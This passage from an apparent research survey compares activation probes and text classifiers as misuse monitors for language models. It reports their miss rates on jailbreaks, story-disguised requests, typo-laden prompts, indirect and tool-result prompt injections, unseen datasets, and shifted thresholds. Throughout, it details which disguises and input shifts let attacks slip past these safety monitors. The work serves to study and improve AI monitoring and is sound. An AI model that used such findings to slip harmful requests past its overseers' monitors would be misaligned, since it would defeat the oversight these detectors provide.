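On known jailbreaks, the selected probe misses about a quarter as many as Flash, and on narrative disguises it misses twice as many.

The probe even did better on known jailbreaks than on the plain attacks. Many of these jailbreaks presumably leave the wording of the request intact, so a ten-token window inside it should still score high. The added text may raise the score further, since jailbreaks tend to look odd. The test cannot confirm this because it includes no harmless requests altered in the same way, and a probe that reacted only to the jailbreak would get the same low miss rate. Flash's miss rate hardly changed, which suggests that Flash mostly judged the underlying request.

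The aggregation rule matters here, as it did on long prompts. The linear probe missed 70.48% of the jailbreaks with a mean and 2.95% with the maximum of a moving average, probably because the added text dilutes the mean. AlphaEvolve's early design missed 42.28%, though it also takes a maximum.

The narrative test has 431 attacks disguised as stories. The published miss rates for short attacks also correspond to whole numbers of attacks out of 431, so each story is probably a rewrite of one of those short attacks. If so, the probe and Flash each missed 37 of the originals (9%), and after the rewriting the probe missed 183 (42%) and Flash missed 89 (21%). The 95% confidence intervals for the disguised attacks are about 38% to 47% for the probe and 17% to 25% for Flash, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

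A story may contain no passage that resembles the short, explicit attacks in the probe's training data. When Flash is used as a text classifier, it also has the advantage of an instruction to look for malicious requests. The probe reads activations that form while the same model processes the story without that instruction, so this advantage does not come from a better grasp of language. Anthropic's 2025 probe that appends a question to the prompt might gain some of the same advantage, but Anthropic published no separate result for stories.

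The selected probe's large gap doesn't mean that the activations lack the information. Rolling attention with the MultiMax rule missed 99 of the stories, only ten more than Flash, and flagged slightly fewer hard negatives. Perhaps only a few scattered tokens give a story away, and averaging over ten tokens hides them. Flash also flags twice as many hard negatives as the selected probe. Pro flags the same number as the selected probe, and the probe trails Pro by nine percentage points on stories, whereas it trails Flash by 22.

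*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a disguised request as a goal combined with a framing. A fluent story contains no strange strings of characters for a detector to flag, and an attacker can put the same goal in countless framings. The researchers trained a small module to split an activation into one part for the goal and another for the framing, then looked for unusual framings. Information about the goal and the framing was concentrated at different layers, so a probe's success on disguised requests may depend on the layer it reads.

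Rahman (2026), in *Truth Lies Deep*, tested this with 100 harmful requests disguised as stories and three small models. Probes on the last layer caught 18% of the requests in one model and 22% in another, while probes about 15% of the way through the models caught 58% to 65%. Rahman argues that the story's harmless context makes the harm harder to detect in later layers. But the test had no harmless stories, so the early probes may have flagged stories in general. The Google DeepMind probes read a layer halfway through Gemini, and the MultiMax result suggests much of the information is still available there.

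### When typos mislead a probe

With misspelt requests, a probe can fail even though the model understands them perfectly well. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, replaced single letters with their neighbors on the keyboard and measured the activations of three small models. At the misspelt token, the activation rotated by 43° to 56° on average, while its length stayed about the same. Rotating an activation of length $R$ by an angle $\theta$ moves it a distance of

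$$2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

which is between $0.73R$ and $0.94R$ for these angles. A linear probe's score changes only to the extent that this movement follows the direction of its weights, but with movements this large, even a small part of one can matter. The effect fades quickly and falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

The group then trained a linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from 29 datasets. The probe read only the end of the user's message. The test messages averaged 3.3 small errors, such as typos, misplaced capitals and wrong punctuation, mostly near the end. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe's miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. The comparison uses a new threshold for the misspelt messages, so a uniform drop in scores can't explain the rise.

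The models still understood the misspelt prompts. A judge model compared 594 pairs of replies to clean and misspelt prompts, and found that in 94.6% of pairs the replying model had interpreted both prompts the same way.

Probes that read more than one token did much better on these errors. The group also tested typos in every second word, far more than most people make. The table shows the percentage-point drop in detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

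| Probe | Errors near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, end of message only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message works well when only a few tokens are wrong, but it was the worst choice when typos were spread throughout it. Attention and MultiMax can give the damaged tokens less influence. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network that still read only the end of the message didn't help.

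Two other remedies still took the reading at a single position. Training on messages with random errors cut the loss from 12 points to 3.7. Adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message cut it to 0.6 points, with the reading taken at the end of that text, where the effect of the typos has mostly faded. David and colleagues then discard the extra text so that it doesn't affect the model's reply.

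They didn't test any text classifiers, so their results don't show that a text classifier would cope better with typos. An early version of one text classifier, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), had a similar problem. It missed 67.5% of harmful Russian requests that looked as if someone had typed them with the wrong keyboard layout. Its training data used slightly different letter substitutions from the test. After the developers matched the substitutions and rebalanced the altered examples in the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%, though the two versions differed in other ways too. The released version still missed 30.7% of requests after an informal rewrite. It also flagged 13.9% of harmless requests with alterations of this kind, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones.

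## How do the two detectors cope with kinds of misuse they were not trained on?

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that a probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 on new prompts from familiar datasets to 0.912 on a dataset missing from its training. The text classifiers in the same study also did badly on some kinds of misuse. One of them caught 97% of plain harmful requests but only 15% of attempts to extract a secret password.

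### Why cross-validation flatters a detector

Developers often test a detector by cross-validation. They divide their data at random into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The detector was not trained on the test prompts, but it was trained on many others from the same datasets.

Training on some of a dataset's prompts helps a detector a great deal on the rest when they all have the same label. Five of Fomin's datasets contain only harmless prompts, and six contain only malicious ones. One of the harmless sets consists of emails from the company Enron. If those were the only emails in the training data, a detector could learn that anything with an email header is harmless. It would do well on emails in cross-validation, since those would also come from Enron. But it would miss instructions that attackers hid in emails, as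 they do throughout LLMail, another of the datasets.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing exposes rules like this. For each dataset $D_i$, the developer trains a detector $f_{-i}$ on all the other datasets and then measures its performance $M$ on $D_i$:

$$\text{result}_i = M(f_{-i},\, D_i)$$

With LLMail left out, a detector that had learned to trust email headers would miss the attacks in it.

### How much accuracy the probes lost

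Fomin's collection has 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a table. Fomin merged two similar password datasets for the main test, leaving 17. The main probe uses activations from Llama 3.1 8B's final layer at the end of the user's message.

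| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Published gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

A point here is 0.01 AUROC. Cross-validation does not predict that the Qwen probes will lose about twice as much as the other two.

The pooled AUROC may overstate the loss somewhat, because it compares scores across datasets and a different probe scores each dataset. If one probe gives lower scores in general, the pooled AUROC falls even when that probe ranks its own dataset correctly. But some probes did rank their own dataset poorly, with AUROCs ranging from 0.994 down to 0.655 on the datasets that contain both classes. The best threshold also varied widely between datasets, so a fixed threshold adds further errors.

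The losses were hard to predict from the kind of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. On InjecAgent, a set of injections delivered through tool results, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and none with the smaller Qwen model. The choice of token also mattered, since reading the activation four tokens later raised detection on HarmBench to 65% but cut it on LLMail from 71% to 29%.

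Fomin also left a whole category out of training at a time, which comes closer to testing a new kind of misuse. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the whole category left out. AdvBench and HarmBench have similar activations, so training on one had apparently improved accuracy on the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the rest of the category changed accuracy by only about one point, so training on the other datasets in those categories had evidently made little difference.

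### Does a probe learn the dataset instead of the attack?

To find out how easily a probe could tell the datasets apart, Fomin trained a classifier to name the source of each prompt. It was right 89.1% of the time using the main probe's activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number represents a single recognizable concept.

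Fomin then checked which of these features a probe could rely on when the datasets changed. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight drops from 10 to 0.3 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 3%, even if it is otherwise stable. Fomin counts features with a retention below 50% as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 were on Gemma (44%). The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cutoff of 30%, and 56% with a cutoff of 70%.

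Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were about as common in harmless prompts as in malicious ones. The other six were clearly more common in malicious prompts, so they would have passed a simple check for correlation with attacks, even though their weights depended heavily on one dataset.

Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts caused the lost accuracy. Deleting all 14 lowered the average AUROC on the datasets with both classes only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features made up for them.

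Fomin tried seven standard remedies, the last of them on Gemma and the rest on Llama. None came close to closing the gap.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penalize features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets slightly more weight | −0.5 |
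| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions is the most informative failure. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the chosen directions must have carried some information about attacks as well as about datasets. Removing the chosen directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Without information about whether a text is an email, a probe may classify fewer malicious emails as safe, but it may also lose information it needs to detect other attacks.

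This part of the study covers only probes. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same prompts could learn to rely on email headers just as easily, and might lose as much accuracy. The gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points therefore don't show that probes generalize worse than text classifiers.

### Which attacks each detector catches

Fomin compared the Llama probe with three existing text classifiers: Llama Guard 3, which is mainly for harmful content; Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier for jailbreaks and injections; and Llama 3.1 8B itself, instructed to label each prompt safe or unsafe. The probe's results come from leave-one-dataset-out testing at a strict threshold.

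| Kind of attack | Probe | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 64.7% | 97.4% | 36.7% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 59.5% | 28.9% | 48.5% | 60.0% |
| Indirect injections | 53.1% | 27.4% | 37.3% | 7.1% |
| Injections through tool results | 91.5% | Not tested | Not tested | 21.5% |
| Password extraction | 68.7% | 15.2% | 100.0% | 31.8% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

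The probe and Llama Guard have similar false-positive rates. Llama Guard catches nearly all plain harmful requests, far more than the probe does, but the probe catches about twice as many jailbreaks and indirect injections as Llama Guard.

In an appendix, Fomin sets the probe's false-positive rate to exactly 3.0% and reports a higher detection rate for indirect injections, 60.4%. A stricter threshold can't catch more attacks, so the two calculations must differ in some other way. In both, the probe's detection rate on these injections is at least 25 percentage points higher than Llama Guard's.

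The detectors' training and intended use probably explain much of the pattern. Llama Guard is built to detect harmful content, and a request to reveal a password or forward an email may contain none. Prompt Guard also reads only text, yet it caught every attempt at password extraction with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, while the probe caught 11.5% at the same rate. A text classifier built for an attack can therefore do far better than a probe trained only on other attacks. Some of the text classifiers may also have been trained on these public datasets, which would inflate their scores, as cross-validation inflates a probe's.

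The prompted model's results depended heavily on the wording of its instruction. In a separate test on about 10,000 prompts, the model caught 11.0% of indirect injections with the original instruction, 23.5% with one that mentioned such injections, and 46.0% with one that had three examples. The probe caught 68.2% at about the same false-positive rate as the version with examples. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised detection to 93.0%, but it then flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. The underlying model was the same throughout, so many of the original misses came from the instruction.

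Two cells are untested for a different reason. In InjecAgent, the attack arrives in the result of a tool call, such as a product page the model looked up. Llama Guard's input format has places for user and assistant messages but none for tool results, and Prompt Guard can't process the descriptions of available tools. More training examples would not help while the format leaves out the part that contains the attack. The probe doesn't have this problem because the monitored model reads the tool results, which affect its activations.

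A developer could still get around the format by writing the tool results as ordinary text. Fomin did this for the prompted Llama model, which then caught 21.5% of the attacks. Access to the attacks was evidently not enough for that detector to catch most of them, but this is little evidence of how Llama Guard would do after a similar change. The empty cells are missing measurements and shouldn't count as misses.

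### Probes that kept their accuracy on new data

The clearest evidence that probes can transfer well comes from a task other than misuse detection. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes for Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as a patient asking about a dangerous symptom, whether or not anyone was misusing the model. They trained the probes on data generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six datasets from other sources, which included chatbot conversations, medical notes, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful replies. The mean AUROC was above 0.91.

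Unlike Fomin's study, this one also includes text classifiers fine-tuned on the same synthetic data as the probes. The probes transferred better than a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B and the one-billion-parameter models, but worse than a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's poor result may be partly due to its training settings, which the group did not tune exhaustively.

A detector with a mean AUROC of 0.91 can still miss many cases when false alarms have to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text classifiers could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

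Several features of the test made it easier than Fomin's. Every dataset had equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, so knowing which dataset a case came from did not reveal its label. GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test data, and the group removed cases with ambiguous scores. The group also chose its probe design using samples from four of the six datasets. Some misleading cues still affected the probe. It gave a high score to a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and the score fell when the group removed the word "emergency".

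A newer study, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), suggests that the choice of task also matters. Checkervarty reused four of those six datasets and added two other tasks: detecting replies that could harm a person, and detecting whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each task covered several kinds of conversation. Checkervarty trained probes for Gemma 3 27B on one kind and tested them on the others.

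| Task | Kinds of conversation | AUROC on other kinds, generated data | AUROC on other kinds, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 6 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

McKenzie and colleagues had picked a favorable case, because their high-stakes task was the one that transferred best. Topic can help a probe decide whether a situation is high-stakes. But in three of the four datasets of harmful replies, each prompt comes with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that relied on topic would do no better than chance.

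Poor transfer also increases the amount of training data a probe needs. Let $K$ be the number of kinds of conversation and $T$ the AUROC when a probe moves between them. Checkervarty estimates how many examples from a mixed set are worth one example of the right kind:

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

$R$ is 1 when transfer is perfect and examples of any kind work, and it equals $K$ when transfer is at chance and only examples of the right kind help. For harmful replies in the real data, the formula gives $1 + 2 \times 3 \times 0.25 = 2.5$, which matches the measured median. It is less accurate for individual datasets, usually coming within a factor of two of the measured value.

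Probes needed few examples to learn a single kind of misuse. The typical probe made half of its eventual gain with about 7 to 17 examples, whatever the task. McKenzie and colleagues likewise found that 32 examples from a target dataset improved their probes significantly, and that with enough such examples the probes did better than the best prompted text classifier. They didn't give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same extra examples, and Checkervarty tested no text classifiers.

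### When harmless requests share the topic

Detectors have more trouble transferring to new kinds of misuse when the new data includes harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used language models to help write pairs of requests on the same subject. One request in each pair asks for harmful help, such as adapting malware for an attack, and the other asks for help with legitimate work, such as analyzing malware after an attack.

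Schwarz trained linear probes for five models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. Their AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on other AdvBench requests and the harmless prompts from XSTest, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At the original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 66 of the 70 harmful requests in the pairs, but they also flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless ones. The harmless XSTest prompts also resemble harmful requests, yet the probes flagged at most three of those 250. A developer who had tested only on XSTest would therefore have expected almost no false alarms.

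Even with new thresholds chosen on some of the matched pairs, the average error on the rest was 23% to 33%, so the thresholds were only part of the problem. Schwarz also trained more flexible probes on the same 200 prompts. These probes flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The activations did contain information that could tell the requests apart. For the three models that Schwarz examined further, probes trained on matched pairs had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs left out of training. They also transferred well to two other sets of pairs, with an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982. A probe trained on about 3,000 reviewed requests in 43 categories reached 0.945 to 0.974 without any training on the matched pairs. That probe used a different method as well as broader data, so either could have contributed to the improvement.

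Schwarz also built two text detectors that used only the frequency of words or short strings of letters. When trained on the original 200 prompts, they did even worse than the probes. Their AUROC dropped from 0.976 and 0.987 to 0.535 and 0.567, barely above chance. It is unsurprising that activations transferred better than these frequencies, since activations come from a language model that has already processed the request. After training on matched pairs, both text detectors reached about 0.95. Schwarz didn't test a language model as a text classifier, so it is unknown whether one would handle these pairs better than the probes.

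### From cyberattacks to weapons or fraud

A company might next face a kind of misuse that its detector's training data leaves out entirely. The production reports don't test this, since each covers only one area, either cyberattacks or weapons. Even Kramár and colleagues, who deliberately made every test set differ from the training data, used only cyberattacks. Alfano and colleagues say extending their probe to biological weapons would require new training data, policies and tests.

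Their results do show how much a new source of data can matter within one area. They trained one version of the Iris probe only on synthetic sessions from their attack-generating system, and another on a mix that also included deployment and vendor data. Both training sets had more than 300,000 labeled chunks. On deployment and vendor sessions, the AUROC restricted to low false-positive rates was 0.698 for the first version and 0.836 for the second. On new synthetic sessions, the first version scored slightly higher, at 0.937 against 0.930, so anyone testing only on those sessions would have chosen the version that does worse on deployment and vendor data.

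Scores fell much less when the training and test data differed but were both synthetic. A probe trained on direct requests scored 0.910 on adversarial ones, compared with 0.917 for a probe trained on adversarial requests. Moving from simulated tools to real ones caused a similarly small drop. Testing on different styles of attack was therefore almost no help in predicting the larger loss on data from other sources.

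Isolated requests are unlike the long agent sessions in the probe's training data, though all the ones tested were still about cybersecurity. On these requests, the full version of the probe scored 0.867 on the same restricted measure, and the three prompted text classifiers scored between 0.877 and 0.893.

When a new kind of misuse appears, a developer can write a new policy for a prompted text classifier without first collecting examples. But a written policy doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the results with different instructions for Llama show. Probes still need examples, though Alfano and colleagues hope to develop ones that also accept a description of what to detect. McKenzie and colleagues warn that developers may overlook a risk when they decide what to monitor.

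It would also be unfair to count every miss in a new area as a failure, because a cyberattack probe that ignores a request for a nerve agent is behaving as it was trained to. A fairer test would be to train a probe and a text classifier to detect harm in general, using the same examples from several areas, and then test both on harmful and harmless requests from an area not covered by those examples.

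## How much of the gap comes from where the thresholds are set?

Most of the miss rates in these comparisons were measured at thresholds that developers had set on a different kind of input. If a new kind of input raises one detector's scores and lowers the other's, setting new thresholds for that input could remove part of the gap between their miss rates.

### How a change in scores becomes a gap in miss rates

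Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The threshold $\tau$ is 2. If a shift adds $\delta$ to every score, the error rates are

$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi(\tau - 3 - \delta), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = 1 - \Phi(\tau - \delta)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Both rates depend only on $\tau - \delta$, so moving the threshold by $\delta$ undoes the shift completely.

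| Change in every score | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.983 |
| Down by 1 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.983 |
| Up by 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.983 |

If a probe's scores fell by 1 and a text classifier's rose by 1, the probe would miss 50% of attacks and the classifier 2.3%. The two detectors would be equally good, but someone who looked only at the miss rates would conclude that the probe had failed on the new inputs.

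Real probes can still rank cases well in a new domain while their thresholds flag too many harmless ones. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a probe and its threshold separately in each of 20 domains, then tried each probe in the other 19. The average AUROC barely fell, from 0.952 to 0.943. But a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless cases flagged a median of 7% in other domains, and in the worst 5% of domain pairings it flagged more than a quarter. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also found more false alarms than expected on AgentDojo, a set of tests for tool-using agents. Its threshold was meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases, but it flagged 14 of the 75 in the test data. It would have flagged about four if the test data had resembled the calibration data.

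Changing the thresholds could not fix the probes' ranking errors on the matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests from Schwarz. The probes' AUROC fell by 0.165 to 0.344 on three other sets of pairs.

### Google DeepMind's threshold rule

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted average of its error rates on validation data:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i \,\text{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

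The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. The paper's data overview lists only short ordinary prompts and short attacks for validation, so the weight of 2 has no effect on the threshold and matters only in the overall score on the test sets. The rule allows one more percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts if that cuts misses on short attacks by more than ten points. It does not limit false positives in legitimate conversations about security.

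The consequences are clearest on multi-turn conversations. The table gives results for the main thresholds and for the stricter ones in the paper's appendix, where a miss has a weight of 1 instead of 5.

| Detector | Attacks missed, main | Harmless flagged, main | Attacks missed, stricter | Harmless flagged, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% | 13.13% | 67.21% |
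| Attention probe, tested with a maximum | 2.70% | 70.49% | 16.22% | 24.59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (no threshold) | 13.51% | 19.67% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

In the main results, the linear probe with the moving-average rule has a much lower miss rate than Flash. The stricter threshold brings its miss rate almost level with Flash's, but the probe still flags 41 of the apparently 61 harmless conversations, while Flash flags only 12. Even with so few conversations, the 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at about 55% to 78% for the probe and 12% to 31% for Flash. The probe is much worse than Flash at telling the harmful and harmless conversations apart, and its miss rate was low in the main results because its threshold was low.

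The attention probe tested with a maximum has almost the same main results as the linear probe, but with the stricter threshold it comes close to Flash on both kinds of error. So the threshold probably caused most of its false alarms in the main results. The probe itself may also have changed, because the group used the weighted error to choose among 100 trained versions of each probe as well. The appendix must report a different version of at least one other design, AlphaEvolve's early probe, because with the stricter threshold it misses fewer multi-turn attacks but more short ones, and moving the threshold alone can't do both.

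Developers can adjust a prompted model only coarsely, by rewriting its instruction. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other instructions on short prompts, but each one traded false positives against misses, and none produced fewer of both than the original.

### The same setting on different inputs

Alfano and colleagues kept each detector's thresholds fixed when the inputs changed. The table shows how many harmless cases each detector flagged at the 5% setting.

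| Detector | Main test sessions | CyberSecEval requests | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 5.44% | 5.73% | 0.56% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.27% | 3.33% | 0.00% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.85% | 2.93% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.75% | 2.27% | 0.09% |

On the main test, the four rates are all close to 5%. On CyberSecEval, the probe flags about twice as many harmless requests as Kimi K3 does, so the same thresholds no longer give a fair comparison.

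CyberSecEval consists of isolated requests. The group used 1,000 harmful requests about techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of cyberattack methods, and 750 harmless security requests from a test of whether models refuse too much. At the 5% setting, the probe detects 78.7% of the harmful requests and Kimi K3 detects 75.5%. But the probe also raises more false alarms, 43 compared with 22.

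At the 1% setting, the probe detects 67.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek 52.7%, but the probe raises 15 false alarms and DeepSeek only one. The published results allow one comparison at nearly equal false-positive rates, between the probe at its 1% setting and DeepSeek at its 5% setting, where DeepSeek raises 17 false alarms. In that comparison, DeepSeek detects 74.8%, about seven points more than the probe.

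The text classifiers' whole-number scores add a smaller distortion. Many sessions tie, so moving the threshold by one point can push a classifier past its target false-alarm rate. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged 38 of the 3,846 harmless validation sessions, while Kimi K3 flagged only 23 because the next threshold would have put it over 1%.

In the coding sessions, the probe's false-positive rate was about a ninth of the 5% target. A company whose users mostly write ordinary code could therefore lower the threshold and probably catch more attacks. The text classifiers judged whole sessions, so their false-positive rates there aren't directly comparable with the probe's.

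The false-positive rate also varies within the main test. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.48% of harmless synthetic sessions, 6.93% of harmless deployment sessions and 9.64% of harmless sessions from the data vendor Handshake. Some groups of users can therefore have a much higher rate than the overall figure of about 5%.

### Noticing the change and resetting the threshold

A company could watch for changes in a detector's scores and reset the threshold when they move. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four text classifiers. The monitor compares recent scores with a reference set from before the change, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

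$$D = \sup_x \left| F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|$$

$F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$, and $D$ is the largest difference at any $x$ between $F(x)$ for the reference scores and $F(x)$ for the recent ones. If 90% of reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 60% of recent ones are, $D$ is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a limit.

Leong ran 800 tests, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased attacks or public jailbreaks. In 86.8% of the tests, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

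These changes were much more abrupt than most real ones, since nearly all the prompts after the switch were harmful. In a simulation with one classifier, the monitor detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of traffic came from the new source. A few attackers among thousands of ordinary users would hardly affect the scores. The monitor also has trouble detecting attacks that fool the classifier, because they get the same low scores as harmless prompts. When Leong used 22 attacks optimized against one classifier, the monitor for that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

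The monitor's threshold can also be wrong for new traffic. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing and code, the monitor's rate of false alarms about a shift rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Detecting a change in the inputs is easier than correcting for it. After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt the classifier's decisions without new labels by giving more weight to old labeled examples that resemble the new inputs. It can leave a case undecided, and it aims to include the true label among the labels it allows in 90% of cases. For three of the four classifiers, the old and new inputs were so easy to separate that all the old examples got the same minimum weight, and the adaptation did almost nothing. Compressing the classifier's internal representation to 32 numbers helped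 two of these three on public jailbreaks. For Llama Guard 3, the share of cases where the allowed labels included the true one rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. But Leong didn't measure how many cases the system left undecided, and a system can reach a high share by allowing both labels.

Resetting a threshold to a target false-positive rate is simpler, but it takes enough harmless examples of the new kind. Suppose a developer puts the threshold just above the highest score among $n$ of them. If the true false-positive rate were $\alpha$, the chance that all $n$ would fall below the threshold is $(1-\alpha)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $\alpha$, the developer needs

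$$(1-\alpha)^n \le 0.05$$

Setting a threshold takes 29 harmless examples for a false-positive rate of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One dataset in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for 10%. The 61 harmless multi-turn conversations in the Google DeepMind test are barely enough for 5%.

### Comparing detectors at equal false-positive rates

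A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Fomin tested two text classifiers for prompt injection, both fine-tuned from the same small language model. Deepset's caught 99.8% of plain harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, while ProtectAI's caught none of the harmful requests and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. These figures don't show whether a higher threshold would make the Deepset classifier useful, because they cover only one threshold for each classifier.

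To compare a probe with a text classifier fairly on a particular shift, a developer needs harmless cases that have undergone the same shift. For long prompts, these would be long harmless prompts, and for stories, harmless stories. The developer then chooses a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and finds, for each detector $d$, the threshold $\tau_d(\alpha)$ that produces it on those harmless cases. The comparison is between the resulting miss rates:

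$$m_d(\alpha) = P\big(\text{score}_d \le \tau_d(\alpha) \mid \text{harmful, shifted}\big)$$

If one detector gives only a yes-or-no answer, the developer can set the other's threshold so that both have the same false-positive rate. Choosing and testing a threshold on the same cases makes a detector look slightly more accurate than it is, so it is better to choose the threshold on half the cases and measure misses on the other half.

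A company that can't reset its thresholds for each kind of input still needs to know the miss rates at its fixed thresholds, because those are the rates its users and attackers will encounter. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) measures changes in ranking and changes in coverage separately, using AUROC for ranking and the detection rate at the chosen threshold for coverage.

The developer should repeat the comparison over a range of values of $\alpha$, because which detector is better may depend on the false-positive rate. On CyberSecEval, the Iris probe has a higher AUROC than Kimi K3 (0.962 against 0.948), but all three text classifiers outperform the probe when the area is measured only over false-positive rates up to 10%. The probe's advantage in the full AUROC comes from false-positive rates too high for a production system.

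## Do the two detectors miss the same cases?

The selected probe missed 26.25% of Google DeepMind's multi-turn attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51%. If a company blocked every conversation that either detector flagged, only the attacks that both missed would get through. Kramár and colleagues don't report how many there were. Based on the two miss rates alone, the number could be anywhere from zero to all the attacks that Flash missed.

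### What two miss rates reveal about shared misses

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two miss rates and $j$ the joint miss rate, the share of attacks that both detectors miss. Then

$$\max(0,\ m_1 + m_2 - 1)\ \le\ j\ \le\ \min(m_1, m_2)$$

The upper limit holds because the detectors can't share more misses than the better one has. The lower limit is above zero only when their miss rates add up to more than 100%, because then both detectors must miss some of the same attacks.

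If the detectors failed independently, $j$ would equal $m_1 m_2$, which is 3.5% for the multi-turn attacks. The limits allow any value from 0 to 13.51%. The table shows the same calculation for all five Google DeepMind attack sets.

| Attacks | Missed by selected probe | Missed by Flash | Joint misses if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8.58% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 0 to 8.58% |
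| Very long | 3.03% | 6.06% | 0.2% | 0 to 3.03% |
| Multi-turn | 26.25% | 13.51% | 3.5% | 0 to 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% | 0.2% | 0 to 2.41% |
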